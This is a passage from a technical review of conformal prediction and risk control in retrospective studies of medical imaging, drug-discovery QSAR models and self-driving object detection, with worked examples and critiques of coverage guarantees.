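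The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital, where both the laboratory and the scanner were new to the system. Using a statistical test that compares new predictions with those in the calibration set, Olsson and colleagues could detect the new scanner from 49 biopsies, the Karolinska slides from 10 and the Stavanger slides from 12. A hospital could run this check before relying on the system, but if it found a shift, it would still have to recalibrate to restore the guarantee.

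A last test used 179 biopsies of rare tissue, a mix of unusual cancers and benign growths that resemble cancer. The system alone got 44 wrong (25%). Conformal prediction reduced the errors to 3 but flagged 143 biopsies (80%). It never gave "benign" as the only answer for a benign growth. It gave both "benign" and "cancer" for most of these growths and only "cancer" for two.

Mehrtens and colleagues warn against trusting an answer because it is the only one in its set, and they cite this study as an example of that mistake. Their objection matters little for the ordinary test biopsies, where 1 of the 619 single answers was wrong. It matters more for the rare tissue, where 3 of 36 (8%) were wrong. A pathologist who skipped those 36 biopsies because the system gave a single answer would have missed the three errors.

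### Grades of spinal narrowing

*Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz, 2022) applied conformal prediction to MRI scans of the lower back. An existing network graded the narrowing of the spinal canal and nerve openings as none, mild, moderate or severe, with up to 18 gradings per patient. The method starts from the most probable grade and adds neighbouring grades, so each prediction set contains only consecutive grades, such as "mild" and "moderate".

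The study used 6,093 gradings from 409 patients and calibrated on a random 5% of the patients, or about 300 gradings. With a target of 90%, average coverage over 100 random splits was 90.1%, and the average prediction set contained 1.28 of the four grades. Coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 points expected for 300 independent gradings. Gradings from the same spine resemble each other, so coverage varied as much as it would with only about 120 independent gradings.

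The 90% guarantee applies to each grading separately. With an average of 15 gradings per patient, a typical report would contain one or two sets that do not include the recorded grade.

### Outlines of polyps

Software that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images can use risk control to limit the share of polyp pixels it misses. The experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* used PraNet, an existing network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and 1,781 images pooled from five public collections. The target was to miss at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average, with 1,000 images for calibration. The average loss on those images must then be at most

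(0.1 × 1,001 − 1) / 1,000 = 9.91%.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the developer reaches this limit. It gives figures for one image with 1,000 polyp pixels and the average for the whole calibration set. The software marks every pixel whose probability is at least the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Pixels marked | Polyp pixels found | Healthy pixels marked | Missed in this image | Average missed, 1,000 images |
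|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 850 | 800 | 50 | 20% | 16.0% |
| 0.30 | 970 | 870 | 100 | 13% | 12.2% |
| 0.20 | 1,070 | 910 | 160 | 9% | 9.95% |
| 0.19 | 1,085 | 914 | 171 | 8.6% | 9.88% |
| 0.10 | 1,290 | 950 | 340 | 5% | 7.1% |

At a cut-off of 0.50, the software misses a fifth of this polyp. Lowering the cut-off adds lower-scoring pixels to the mask, many of them around the edge. At 0.20 the average loss is below 10% but still above 9.91%. If the developer lowers the cut-off in steps of 0.01, the search ends at 0.19. A cut-off of 0.10 would find more of the polyp but double the number of healthy pixels in the mask. The hospital then uses 0.19 for every new image, including any where the software still misses half the polyp.

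*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) writes the same rule in terms of pixel probabilities, but its formula selects the lowest cut-off that meets the limit. The intended cut-off must be the highest, because a cut-off of zero marks the whole image and so always meets the limit.

In the real experiment, the average loss on the 781 remaining images was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits. In theory, it should be between 9.8% and 10%, so the method was hardly more conservative than necessary. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, which suggests that the loss exceeded 10% in nearly half the splits. The paper shows the mask sizes only as a histogram.

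Later work has tried to reduce the healthy tissue in the masks. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained PraNet further with risk control built into the training, instead of applying it only afterwards. On the same polyp task, this lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead limited the share of marked pixels that are healthy, a loss that the standard proof doesn't cover. On 1,798 polyp images, 500 of them used for calibration, ordinary risk control and a variant designed for such losses gave almost identical results over 100 random splits.

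### Reconstructed knee scans

An MRI scanner can finish sooner if it takes fewer measurements and a network fills in the rest, but the network may add details that aren't real. In *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022) attached an interval to every pixel of such reconstructions. They took complete knee scans, discarded three quarters of the measurements, and trained a network to recover the original image along with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. They then calibrated the intervals by multiplying all their widths by a single factor.

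The study used 3,474 image slices for calibration and the same number for testing. The goal was for at most 10% of pixels to fall outside their intervals on average, with 90% confidence in the calibration. Hoeffding's inequality would have allowed at most 8.2% of pixels in the calibration slices to fall outside their intervals. The study used a tighter bound, which allows a higher percentage.

The method met the target with all four ways of estimating the limits. Quantile regression, which learns the two limits separately, gave the narrowest intervals, though the widths are shown only in plots. In one example, the network drew a structure that wasn't in the complete scan, and the intervals there were wide. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that intervals will be wide around such errors. Each slice has 102,400 pixels, so about 10,000 of them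 may lie outside their intervals. These could include every pixel of a small, 200-pixel tear, and the method would still meet the target.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) also uses quantile regression, in a module that developers can retrain for any reconstruction network.

### Certified outlines in chest X-rays

None of these guarantees protects against someone who alters the image. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied randomized smoothing to medical image segmentation, which they believed was new. They added noise to each image, removed most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures), and passed the result to an ordinary segmentation network. Neither network needed special training.

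The method needs no calibration set. It labels every pixel in 100 noisy copies of each image, counts each copy's label as a vote, and certifies a pixel's label if a statistical test indicates that the label would win more than 75% of all possible votes. That share corresponds to a certified radius of 0.67σ. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels requires 262,144 such tests, with a total error probability of 0.1%. One hundred copies are enough because the 75% threshold is fixed in advance. Even with the simplest correction for that many tests, a pixel passes if at least 97 of the 100 copies agree on its label.

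Laousy and colleagues measured the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives the certified scores for the best of their three networks on a public collection of 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which they used for testing.

| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
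| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The method still works on large organs when noise is added, but not on thin bones, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to certify the outline of a small tumour. The scores also exclude pixels on which the method abstained, and the excluded areas around the collarbones grew as the noise increased. The radius is also small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.67 spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image alters each pixel by only a third of an 8-bit brightness level.

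### Vision-language models with few labels

The networks in these older studies learned their task from hundreds or thousands of labelled images. Newer medical models learn from images paired with text and can perform a new task without labelled examples, though not very well. In 2025, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues studied nine tasks covering tissue slides, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, with one specialised model for each kind of image. Adapting the models with 16 labelled images per class raised average accuracy by about 17 percentage points, to roughly 67%.

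With 4 to 19 classes per task, this means 64 to 304 labelled images for both adaptation and calibration. Full conformal prediction kept average coverage near the target, but some individual tasks still missed it, even with the unadapted models, which had not been trained on the calibration images. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues give two reasons besides chance. The test images come from other patients, and the calibration set has equal numbers from each class, unlike real patient populations. Collecting 16 examples of every disease breaks exchangeability unless the diseases are equally common in the clinic.

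### Coverage by patient group

In the spinal study, coverage averaged 90.1% but differed greatly between levels of the spine. The table lists the levels from top to bottom, and severity is on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Disc level | Average severity | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12–L1 | 0.04 | 98.6% | 1.04 |
| L1–L2 | 0.18 | 95.4% | 1.12 |
| L2–L3 | 0.48 | 90.1% | 1.26 |
| L3–L4 | 0.75 | 85.7% | 1.42 |
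| L4–L5 | 1.06 | 83.2% | 1.48 |
| L5–S1 | 0.71 | 85.7% | 1.41 |

Coverage was lowest at the discs where disease was most common. Two thirds of all gradings were "none", and the easy upper discs raised average coverage enough to make up for errors at the lower ones. Mild and moderate narrowing also had lower coverage than no narrowing or severe narrowing, despite having larger prediction sets.

Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions, using 500 images for calibration. The method met its coverage target overall, but it exceeded the target only for ordinary moles and fell short for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

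*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) divides polyps into the smallest 70%, the next 25% and the largest 5%. Standard risk control kept the average loss below the 10% target, but the loss exceeded 10% in both groups of larger polyps. The proposed method weights the groups 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, so the largest polyps count most. It was the most cautious of the methods tested. A 10% limit on this weighted average would still allow a 15% loss for the largest polyps if the other two groups had none, so a hospital that wants a 10% limit for each group needs separate thresholds.

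These comparisons are by disease and anatomy. Olsson, Lu, Mehrtens, Silva-Rodríguez and their colleagues don't report coverage by age or ethnicity, and the Stockholm trial included only men within a twenty-year age range. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with enough labels to set separate thresholds should use those labels to train a better classifier instead. That would probably help more patients on average, but it wouldn't guarantee anything for the group with poor coverage.

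### Whether the sets are small enough to help

If no set had more than two grades, an average of 1.28 would mean that 72% of the gradings got a single grade and the rest got two. Another method that Lu and colleagues tested also reached 90% coverage, but its sets contained an average of 3.44 of the four grades, which gives a radiologist almost no information.

A pair of answers is more helpful when both lead to the same treatment. "None or mild" may lead to the same advice. Doctors often monitor grade 1 prostate cancer without treating it, so "grade 1 or grade 2" can leave the main decision open. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the prediction sets contained both and were therefore useless for deciding on treatment.

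Large sets may still be useful as a warning. Lu and colleagues ranked patients by average set size and had an experienced neuroradiologist define what counted as a significant abnormality in the image. Of the 70 patients with the largest sets, 17 had one: 11 had metal implants, four had moved during the scan, one had a large tumour in the spinal canal and one had a severe congenital condition. In a random sample of 70, five patients had an abnormality, all implants. A radiologist who reviewed the patients with the largest sets would find more than three times as many abnormalities as in the random sample, though 53 of the 70 patients would have none.

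### From stored images to patient care

Olsson and colleagues estimated the results if pathologists read the flagged biopsies and the system diagnosed the rest. The combined diagnoses separated cancer from benign tissue slightly better than the system alone, scoring 99.9% compared with 99.7%, where 100% is perfect. But no pathologist took part in this experiment. The calculation assumed expert accuracy on every flagged biopsy, even though these are the ones most likely to be difficult. The experiment also didn't test whether pathologists read differently after seeing a flag, or grow careless about biopsies without one.

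Coverage is also measured against labels, which can be wrong. Lu and colleagues took the grades they treated as correct from radiology reports, using a keyword search, so their 90% coverage measures agreement with what a radiologist wrote, including any mistakes. In the prostate study, one pathologist supplied most of the reference grades.

Researchers can't tell from stored images whether patients do better either. A missed cancer counts as one error whether it would have killed the man or never troubled him, and the figures include no penalty for an unnecessary second reading. To measure the effect on treatment, waiting times or survival, researchers would have to give the prediction sets to doctors and follow the patients. Olsson and colleagues list the lack of prospective validation among their study's limitations, and Lu and colleagues call for prospective tests in more realistic clinical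 settings.

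## Retrospective studies in drug discovery

In drug discovery, the labels come from laboratory assays. An early mistake can mean wasting an assay on a false lead or missing a compound that might have become a drug, and it usually costs money before it can harm a patient.

Chemists use quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models to help decide which compounds to test. They describe each molecule with numbers, such as its weight and a list of zeros and ones recording which small fragments it contains, and train a model on molecules with known assay results. The model predicts either a number, such as the dose that blocks half of a protein's activity, or a class, such as active or inactive. Active compounds are rare in large screens, often about one in a hundred.

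### The applicability domain

A model trained on one family of molecules may be useless on another. QSAR developers therefore specify an applicability domain, the set of molecules for which they expect reliable predictions. *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery* (Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, 2019) reports that developers usually define this domain by distance from the training molecules or by signs of uncertainty within the model, such as disagreement between its parts.

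Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, describe the weakness of this practice. International guidance defines the domain by the reliability of predictions, but most tools measure similarity. A compound close to the training molecules can get a bad prediction if a small structural difference sharply changes its activity, and an unfamiliar compound can get a good one. Different tools also give the same compound different scores, and none of the scores can be converted into a guaranteed error rate.

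Conformal prediction let chemists choose their error rate. Eklund, Norinder and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Conformal Prediction in QSAR*, tested it on five data sets and found that one of two scores gave intervals almost as narrow as the model's errors. The same four researchers (Norinder et al., 2014) then presented it as a transparent and flexible alternative to the applicability domain, using ten public data sets. The method required little extra computation and worked with random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the answer), which many chemists already used.

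### Intervals for measured activity

In *Development and Evaluation of Conformal Prediction Methods for QSAR* (2023), Xu, Liaw and colleagues at the drug company Merck evaluated conformal intervals on 38 data sets. Of these, 23 came from ChEMBL, a public database of assay results, and 15 from a competition that Merck ran in 2012. They used a residual score scaled according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree about a molecule.

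Earlier studies often set this scale to eˢ, where s is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. If s rises from 0.05 to 0.15, eˢ rises only from 1.05 to 1.16, so the interval widens by about a tenth even though the disagreement has tripled. Xu and colleagues propose the scale

σ = a × tanh(z) + b,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds its average, b is the model's average error, and a lies between 0 and b. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so one extreme value of s can't produce an enormous interval. With a = 0, all intervals have the same width. With a = 0.8b, a molecule with z = 1 gets an interval about four times as wide as a molecule with z = −1. The software picks the value of a that makes coverage most even across four groups of molecules, from those with the narrowest intervals to those with the widest.

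Xu and colleagues report valid and efficient intervals on these data sets and in simulations. They left out the later compounds in each Merck data set, so the evaluation doesn't test the intervals on new chemistry. They also tuned the parameter *a* on the calibration set. If they then used the same compounds to set the final threshold, the guarantee is no longer exact, though tuning a single number probably weakens it only slightly.

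Jeliazkova and colleagues compared conformal intervals with an applicability domain. They added conformal prediction, without retraining, to more than 100 existing models on VEGA, a free platform for predicting toxicity and other properties. VEGA gives every prediction a domain index from 0 to 1. With a coverage target of 90%, all but one of the models that predict numbers had coverage between 85% and 95%. Coverage was 88.8% for compounds with a low index and 99.2% for those with a high one. For 80% of the 52 properties tested, intervals tended to be narrower when the index was higher, but the correlation was usually modest (median rank correlation −0.33).

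These coverage figures combine test compounds with training compounds, which probably makes them too favourable. Jeliazkova and colleagues then applied 44 of the models to about 500,000 chemicals in a United States government inventory. Half of the predictions had a domain index below 0.5, and their intervals spanned 47% of the range of training values on average. The study had no measured values for these chemicals, so the coverage is unknown. The domain index is still useful as a warning that the calibration compounds may not resemble the new ones.

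### Rare actives

*Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2016) used five large screens from the public database PubChem, in which 1.0% to 1.2% of compounds were active. An ordinary 95% guarantee is useless for such data, because a program that labels every compound inactive has about 99% coverage without finding any active ones.

They therefore used Mondrian calibration, with separate thresholds for active and inactive compounds. Their most detailed results come from a screen for compounds that suppress the growth of cells lacking a tumour-suppressor gene. They calibrated on about 28,000 compounds, of which roughly 340 were active. The table gives average results for 10,000 test compounds, including about 115 actives.

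| Confidence | Called active: true actives | Called active: inactives | Called inactive: true actives | Called inactive: inactives | Both answers | Actives among those called active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48 | 94 | 1 | 1,045 | 8,812 | 34% |
| 95% | 67 | 490 | 5 | 3,092 | 6,345 | 12% |
| 90% | 76 | 999 | 11 | 4,704 | 4,210 | 7% |
| 80% | 87 | 1,982 | 23 | 6,929 | 979 | 4% |

At 90% confidence, which tolerates a 10% error rate, the error rate was 9.2% for actives and 10.1% for inactives. A laboratory could have skipped the 4,715 compounds predicted to be inactive, avoiding 47% of its assays and missing only 11 of the 115 actives.

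The compounds predicted active are a much poorer shortlist. At 90% confidence, the guarantee can hold even if a tenth of the roughly 9,885 inactives are predicted active, far more than the total number of actives. Even at 99%, two thirds of the compounds predicted active were inactive. In another of the five screens, the compounds predicted active at 99% confidence included on average only 4 true actives and 98 inactives, although the guarantee held there too.

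Separate calibration also helps when the imbalance is milder. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) predicted whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain. About a quarter of their 1,975 compounds did not. With a 90% coverage target and calibration compounds that resembled the test compounds, Mondrian calibration raised coverage of this minority from 87% to 94%. The average prediction set grew from 1.10 to 1.19 answers.

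### Activity against 550 proteins

*Large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods and their applications* (Bosc, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary random forests with Mondrian conformal prediction on 550 human proteins from ChEMBL, half of which had fewer than about 390 compounds. The study held back a random fifth of each protein's compounds for testing and repeated the split 100 times. The conformal version used the same kind of forest but had to set aside 30% of its training compounds for calibration.

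The ordinary forests averaged 81% accuracy, with active and inactive compounds weighted equally. The conformal version's accuracy depends on how one counts compounds it labels both active and inactive. Bosc and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, counting these compounds as correct the first time and incorrect the second. Both times, they counted compounds given neither label as incorrect.

They considered a model good if its accuracy was at least 70%, and 505 of the ordinary forests met this standard. At 90% confidence, all 550 conformal models met it if a prediction of "both" counted as correct, but only 208 did if it counted as incorrect.

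### What "both" and "neither" mean

In a 2019 letter to the journal, *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods*, Krstajic asked how anyone could turn a prediction of "both" classes into a correct classification in practice. He also asked to see the accuracy for compounds that were assigned a single class. In *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings* (2020), he added that 950 "both" predictions and 50 empty ones would count as a valid 95% result, even though a chemist couldn't use them to tell which class any compound belonged to.

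He is right about the scoring. If "both" counts as correct, accuracy is the same as coverage, which conformal prediction guarantees for any model, so almost every model with a 90% target will pass a 70% test. If a random forest's votes had nothing to do with activity, a 90% guarantee for each class would give both answers for 80% of compounds, only "active" for 10% and only "inactive" for 10%, and half of the single answers would be wrong.

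The next table compares this uninformative model with the averages from Bosc and colleagues. The last row gives the figure Krstajic wanted, estimated here from those averages.

| | 70% confidence | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | Uninformative model, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 1% | 8% | 32% | 80% |
| Neither answer | 16% | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy, "both" counted as correct | 74% | 84% | 94% | 90% |
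| Accuracy, "both" counted as incorrect | 73% | 76% | 62% | 10% |
| Accuracy of single answers | About 88% | About 86% | About 91% | 50% |

The single answers were more accurate than the ordinary forests' 81%, the one potential benefit that Krstajic acknowledges. But an ordinary forest would probably also be more accurate if it could skip the third of compounds with the closest votes. A study would have to compare the two methods when they skip the same number of compounds to show that conformal prediction chooses better ones to skip.

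A chemist can also act on a prediction of "both". Bosc and colleagues suggest keeping such compounds in a first broad screen and dropping them when choosing a few for detailed study. They modelled hERG, a heart channel whose blockage can cause dangerous arrhythmia. If the chemist treats "both" as a warning at 90% confidence, the conformal model catches 92% of the blockers and clears 65% of the harmless compounds, while the ordinary forest catches 83% and clears 81%. A safety team might well prefer the conformal model. Counting "both" as correct gives 92% for each class, but no way of acting on it can achieve this, because the team must treat each compound as either a blocker or harmless.

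Krstajic's example of 950 "both" answers and 50 empty ones can't come from a single run with random forest votes, since the vote shares for two classes add up to 1. If the method keeps any class with at least 35% of the votes at 90% confidence, a compound with half the votes for each class gets both answers, and every compound gets at least one. At 70% confidence, the cut-off might rise to 60%, and the same compound would get neither answer. The results in Bosc and colleagues include "both" and empty answers at the same confidence level because they combine many proteins and many random splits.

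When vote shares are the score, an empty set, which contains neither answer, means only that the vote was close and the confidence level low. This casts doubt on a common interpretation of empty sets. Bosc and colleagues suggest, and Krstajic agrees in a letter, that such a compound is too unlike the training molecules and so lies outside the applicability domain. In a later paper, Krstajic raises the related objection that a forest's vote share doesn't measure how different a compound is from the training set. Unfamiliar compounds may often get close votes. At 80% confidence, the share of empty sets rose from 4% to 27% for compounds from a later release of the database. But the trees in a forest can also vote almost unanimously on a molecule unlike any in the training set.

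Norinder's 2014 paper illustrates the method with 21 calibration compounds, and Krstajic calculates that the forest classified only 11 of them correctly. With these compounds, at 80% confidence, the method predicts both classes for a new compound whenever the first class gets between 15% and 92% of the votes. This wide range shows that the forest is nearly useless. Krstajic complains that an example with a good forest would have shown readers how many correct single-class predictions the method replaces with "both".

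Bosc, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) replied in *Reply to “Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR”* that their title followed the field's conventions by leaving out random forests, and that they expected little extra variation from different calibration splits. They didn't respond to the objection about counting "both" as correct, but they invited Krstajic to run the analyses he had proposed on their public data.

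Krstajic also disputes Cortés-Ciriano and Bender's statement that conformal prediction limits the number of false positives. With Mondrian calibration, it limits the share of inactives that the model labels active, as the PubChem results show, but not the share of inactives among the compounds labeled active. The second share matters more to a chemist paying for assays.

### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès published a method in 2023 that controls this second quantity. Conformal selection produces a shortlist whose expected share of false leads, called the false discovery rate, is at most a chosen level q. It treats each candidate as inactive until the evidence suggests otherwise. Srivastava and Kassetty give a p-value that breaks ties at random. A slightly more cautious version without the randomness is

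p = (1 + number of inactive calibration compounds with a prediction at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of all calibration compounds, active and inactive. A small p-value means that few known inactives had such a high predicted activity. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, then decides where the shortlist ends:

1. The chemist sorts the m candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
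2. The k-th candidate gets the limit qk/m.
3. The chemist finds the last candidate whose p-value is within its limit, and selects it and every candidate above it.

Suppose there are 99 calibration compounds and eight candidates, and the chemist accepts 20% false leads. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Inactives predicted at least as high | p-value | Limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
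| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0.03 | 0.050 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 0.08 | 0.075 | Yes |
| D | 8 | 0.09 | 0.100 | Yes |
| E | 14 | 0.15 | 0.125 | No |
| F | 26 | 0.27 | 0.150 | No |
| G | 41 | 0.42 | 0.175 | No |
| H | 66 | 0.67 | 0.200 | No |

D is the last candidate within its limit, so the shortlist is A to D. This includes C, even though C exceeds its own limit.

The chance that a candidate is inactive and has a p-value of 0.09 or less is at most 9%, so the expected number of such false leads among eight candidates is at most 0.72. Dividing by the four selected compounds gives 18%, which is below 20%. If the chemist had taken every candidate with a p-value up to 0.2, the same calculation would give up to 1.6 expected false leads among five compounds, or 32%. The full proof also has to account for the cut-off depending on the data and for all the p-values using the same calibration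 set.

Large screens need many calibration compounds. With 99, no p-value can be below 0.01. If the chemist screens 10,000 candidates at q = 0.2, the limit doesn't reach 0.01 until the 500th candidate, so the shortlist is empty unless at least 500 compounds qualify. With 999 calibration compounds, at least 50 must qualify.

Srivastava and Kassetty tested conformal selection on 4,200 compounds with measured lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water. A compound counted as a hit if its lipophilicity would rank in the top fifth of the training compounds. The table shows averages over 18 runs in which the calibration compounds resembled the candidates. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out runs that selected nothing.

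| Chosen limit on false leads | Measured false discovery rate | Runs with an empty shortlist | Average number selected | False leads when the shortlist wasn't empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 67% | 0.7 | About 42% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 33% | 15.9 | About 25% |
| 30% | 30.2% | 17% | 72.2 | About 36% |

All three measured rates are statistically consistent with the guarantee. But an empty shortlist counts as having no false leads, so the average share of false leads in the non-empty shortlists was higher than the chosen limit. With only 18 runs, these figures are rough, particularly at the 10% limit, where only six runs selected any compounds. When the calibration compounds instead shared their core structures with the training set and the candidates did not, the false discovery rate at the 20% limit was 30.3%.

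Conformal selection didn't find better compounds than the model's ranking either. At the 20% limit, 66.1% of the selected compounds were hits, compared with 65.7% when Srivastava and Kassetty took the same number from the top of the ranking. This is expected because the p-values follow that ranking except for ties, and the method sets how far down it the chemist goes.

Srivastava and Kassetty removed the 20% of compounds with the most uncertain predictions, those with the widest conformal intervals, before picking the top 124 by prediction. This lowered the share of hits from 61.5% to 59.1%. Their calibration step widens every interval by the same amount, so the original model's uncertainty alone determined which compounds they removed.

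The experiment covers one type of model and one measured property. The valid shortlists also required 428 labelled compounds with new core structures, which a team starting on a new chemical series won't have yet. Jin and Candès have extended the method to reweighted calibration data, and Srivastava and Kassetty suggest this extension as a possible remedy but didn't test it.

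## Retrospective studies in self-driving perception

Unlike a chemist, who knows how many compounds a model has to assess, the software in a self-driving car has to determine how many objects are in front of the camera. It uses an object detector, a network that draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box with a score below a threshold.

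A developer can try to guarantee that the detector's box encloses the whole object, that a set of classes contains the true one, or that the detector finds the object. Most studies deal with the first two. They use recorded driving images on which people have marked the correct boxes, and match the detector's boxes to the marked ones. They then calibrate on some of the matched pairs and measure coverage on the rest.

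### Adding a margin to a box

Suppose the detector draws a box around a pedestrian. For each side of the box, the nonconformity score is how far the pedestrian's true edge lies outside the predicted one. The developer computes a threshold from the calibration scores for that side and moves the side outwards by that amount.

If each side had its own 90% guarantee, the four error rates could add up to 40%, and the guarantee for the whole box would be only 60%. To guarantee 90% for the box, the developer uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 10% error rate by four, giving 2.5% for each side. With 999 matched pedestrians for calibration, the margin for each side is then the 975th smallest score instead of the 900th.

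If these margins are 9 pixels on the left and right, 6 at the top and 12 at the bottom, the box grows to 98 by 178 pixels, a 36% increase in area. The same margins enlarge a distant pedestrian's box from 10 by 20 pixels to 28 by 38, more than five times the original area. A scaled margin, which depends on each box's predicted error, can avoid much of this waste.

Dividing the budget by four is often more cautious than necessary, because a parked van that hides half a pedestrian can cause errors on several edges at once. The developer can instead use the largest of the four errors as each box's single score. The 900th smallest of 999 scores then gives a 90% guarantee without dividing the budget. However, all four sides get the same margin unless the developer first divides each error by a predicted size.

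### Coverage and box size on recorded driving

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to de Grancey and colleagues, who put fixed margins around detected pedestrians in 2022. They compared guarantees for single coordinates, whole boxes and whole images, and concluded that the first two suited pedestrian detection better.

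In 2024, Timans and colleagues added the object's class, using a method that first builds a set of possible classes and then applies the largest margin that any of them requires. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that the method covered 88% of boxes on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, against a target of 90%. Intervals from an ensemble of networks covered only 21%. Timans and colleagues also tested the method on two collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K.

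Ries and colleagues compared fixed and scaled margins on the driving datasets KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, which consists of unusual road scenes. Their detector predicts each edge's uncertainty in the same forward pass as the box, so scaling the margins requires no ensemble. The table gives averages over 100 random splits, and its scaled margins use the detector's raw uncertainty. Overlap is the area shared by the enlarged box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover together.

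| Collection | Matched boxes | Coverage, fixed margins | Coverage, scaled margins | Overlap, fixed margins | Overlap, scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| BDD100K | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 43% | 46% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 45% | 51% |

These experiments allowed a 10% error rate on each side of a box, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box was only 60%. If the four errors were independent, coverage would be about 66%. The measured coverage of 70% to 75% suggests that errors on different sides tend to occur together.

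The boxes were large for such a weak guarantee. When an enlarged box fully encloses the object, the overlap is the fraction of the box's area that the object fills. An overlap of 43% on BDD100K therefore means that a typical enlarged box had more than twice the area of the object.

Scaled margins gave tighter boxes, but partly because their coverage was lower. A second experiment on KITTI was a fairer comparison. It allowed a 5% error on each side and took the class into account as Timans and colleagues had done. Both kinds of margin then covered 88% of boxes, and scaling raised the overlap from 59% to 70%.

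The class sets in that experiment had a target of 99% and contained an average of 1.77 classes. The extra classes were of little use, since the detector's first choice was already right more than 99% of the time. Ries and colleagues combine the two guarantees by multiplying them, 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2%, which assumes that class errors and box errors are not negatively correlated. Adding the allowed error rates of 1% and 20% gives a combined guarantee of 79% without any assumption about how the errors are correlated, so multiplying gains only 0.2 percentage points.

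Ries and colleagues took the detector they had trained on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, which they describe as a test under distribution shift. But they also used CODA images for calibration, so the calibration and test images came from the same source. The unfamiliar scenes affected the quality of the detector's boxes, but the guarantee on the margins still applied.

In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues trained a small network to predict the margins from 13 features of each box, such as its position, shape and score. They calibrated on the largest of the four errors, so they didn't need to split the allowed miss rate four ways. On COCO, BDD100K and Cityscapes, the average interval was 46% to 54% narrower at about 90% coverage.

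The training targets are 90% coverage for small objects, 89% for medium ones and 85% for objects at least about 96 pixels across. This order seems wrong for driving, because the objects that fill the most pixels are often the closest. A developer concerned about nearby pedestrians should calibrate coverage for them separately.

### Pixels instead of boxes

Many driving systems also use segmentation networks. Hashemi and colleagues' Cityscapes certificates concern whether the pixel labels stay the same under small disturbances, not whether the original labels were correct.

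Risk control can provide a guarantee about correctness, as it does for polyps, if the loss is the share of pedestrian pixels that the software fails to mark. Ries and colleagues suggest similarly extending their scaled margins to outlines and segmentation masks by applying risk control to the area that an object occupies.

The choice of loss matters even more here than in medicine. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a distant pedestrian may fill 1,000 of them. A guarantee that 95% of all pixels are labelled correctly would allow about 105,000 errors per image, enough to miss a hundred such pedestrians. Even with a limit on missed pedestrian pixels, the software could find one large pedestrian nearby and miss several small ones.

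### Objects the detector misses

A serious weakness of the coverage figures for boxes is that they count only objects the detector has found. An undetected pedestrian has no box, so there is no error to measure and nothing to enlarge. Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians, the detector finds 80 of them, and the enlarged boxes enclose 90% of those. The reported coverage would be 90%, but only 72 of the 100 pedestrians would be inside a box.

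A developer can make the results look better by finding fewer objects. Raising the score threshold discards the detector's least certain boxes, many of which are also badly placed. The remaining boxes need smaller margins for the same 90% guarantee, and the calculation leaves out any pedestrians the detector now misses.

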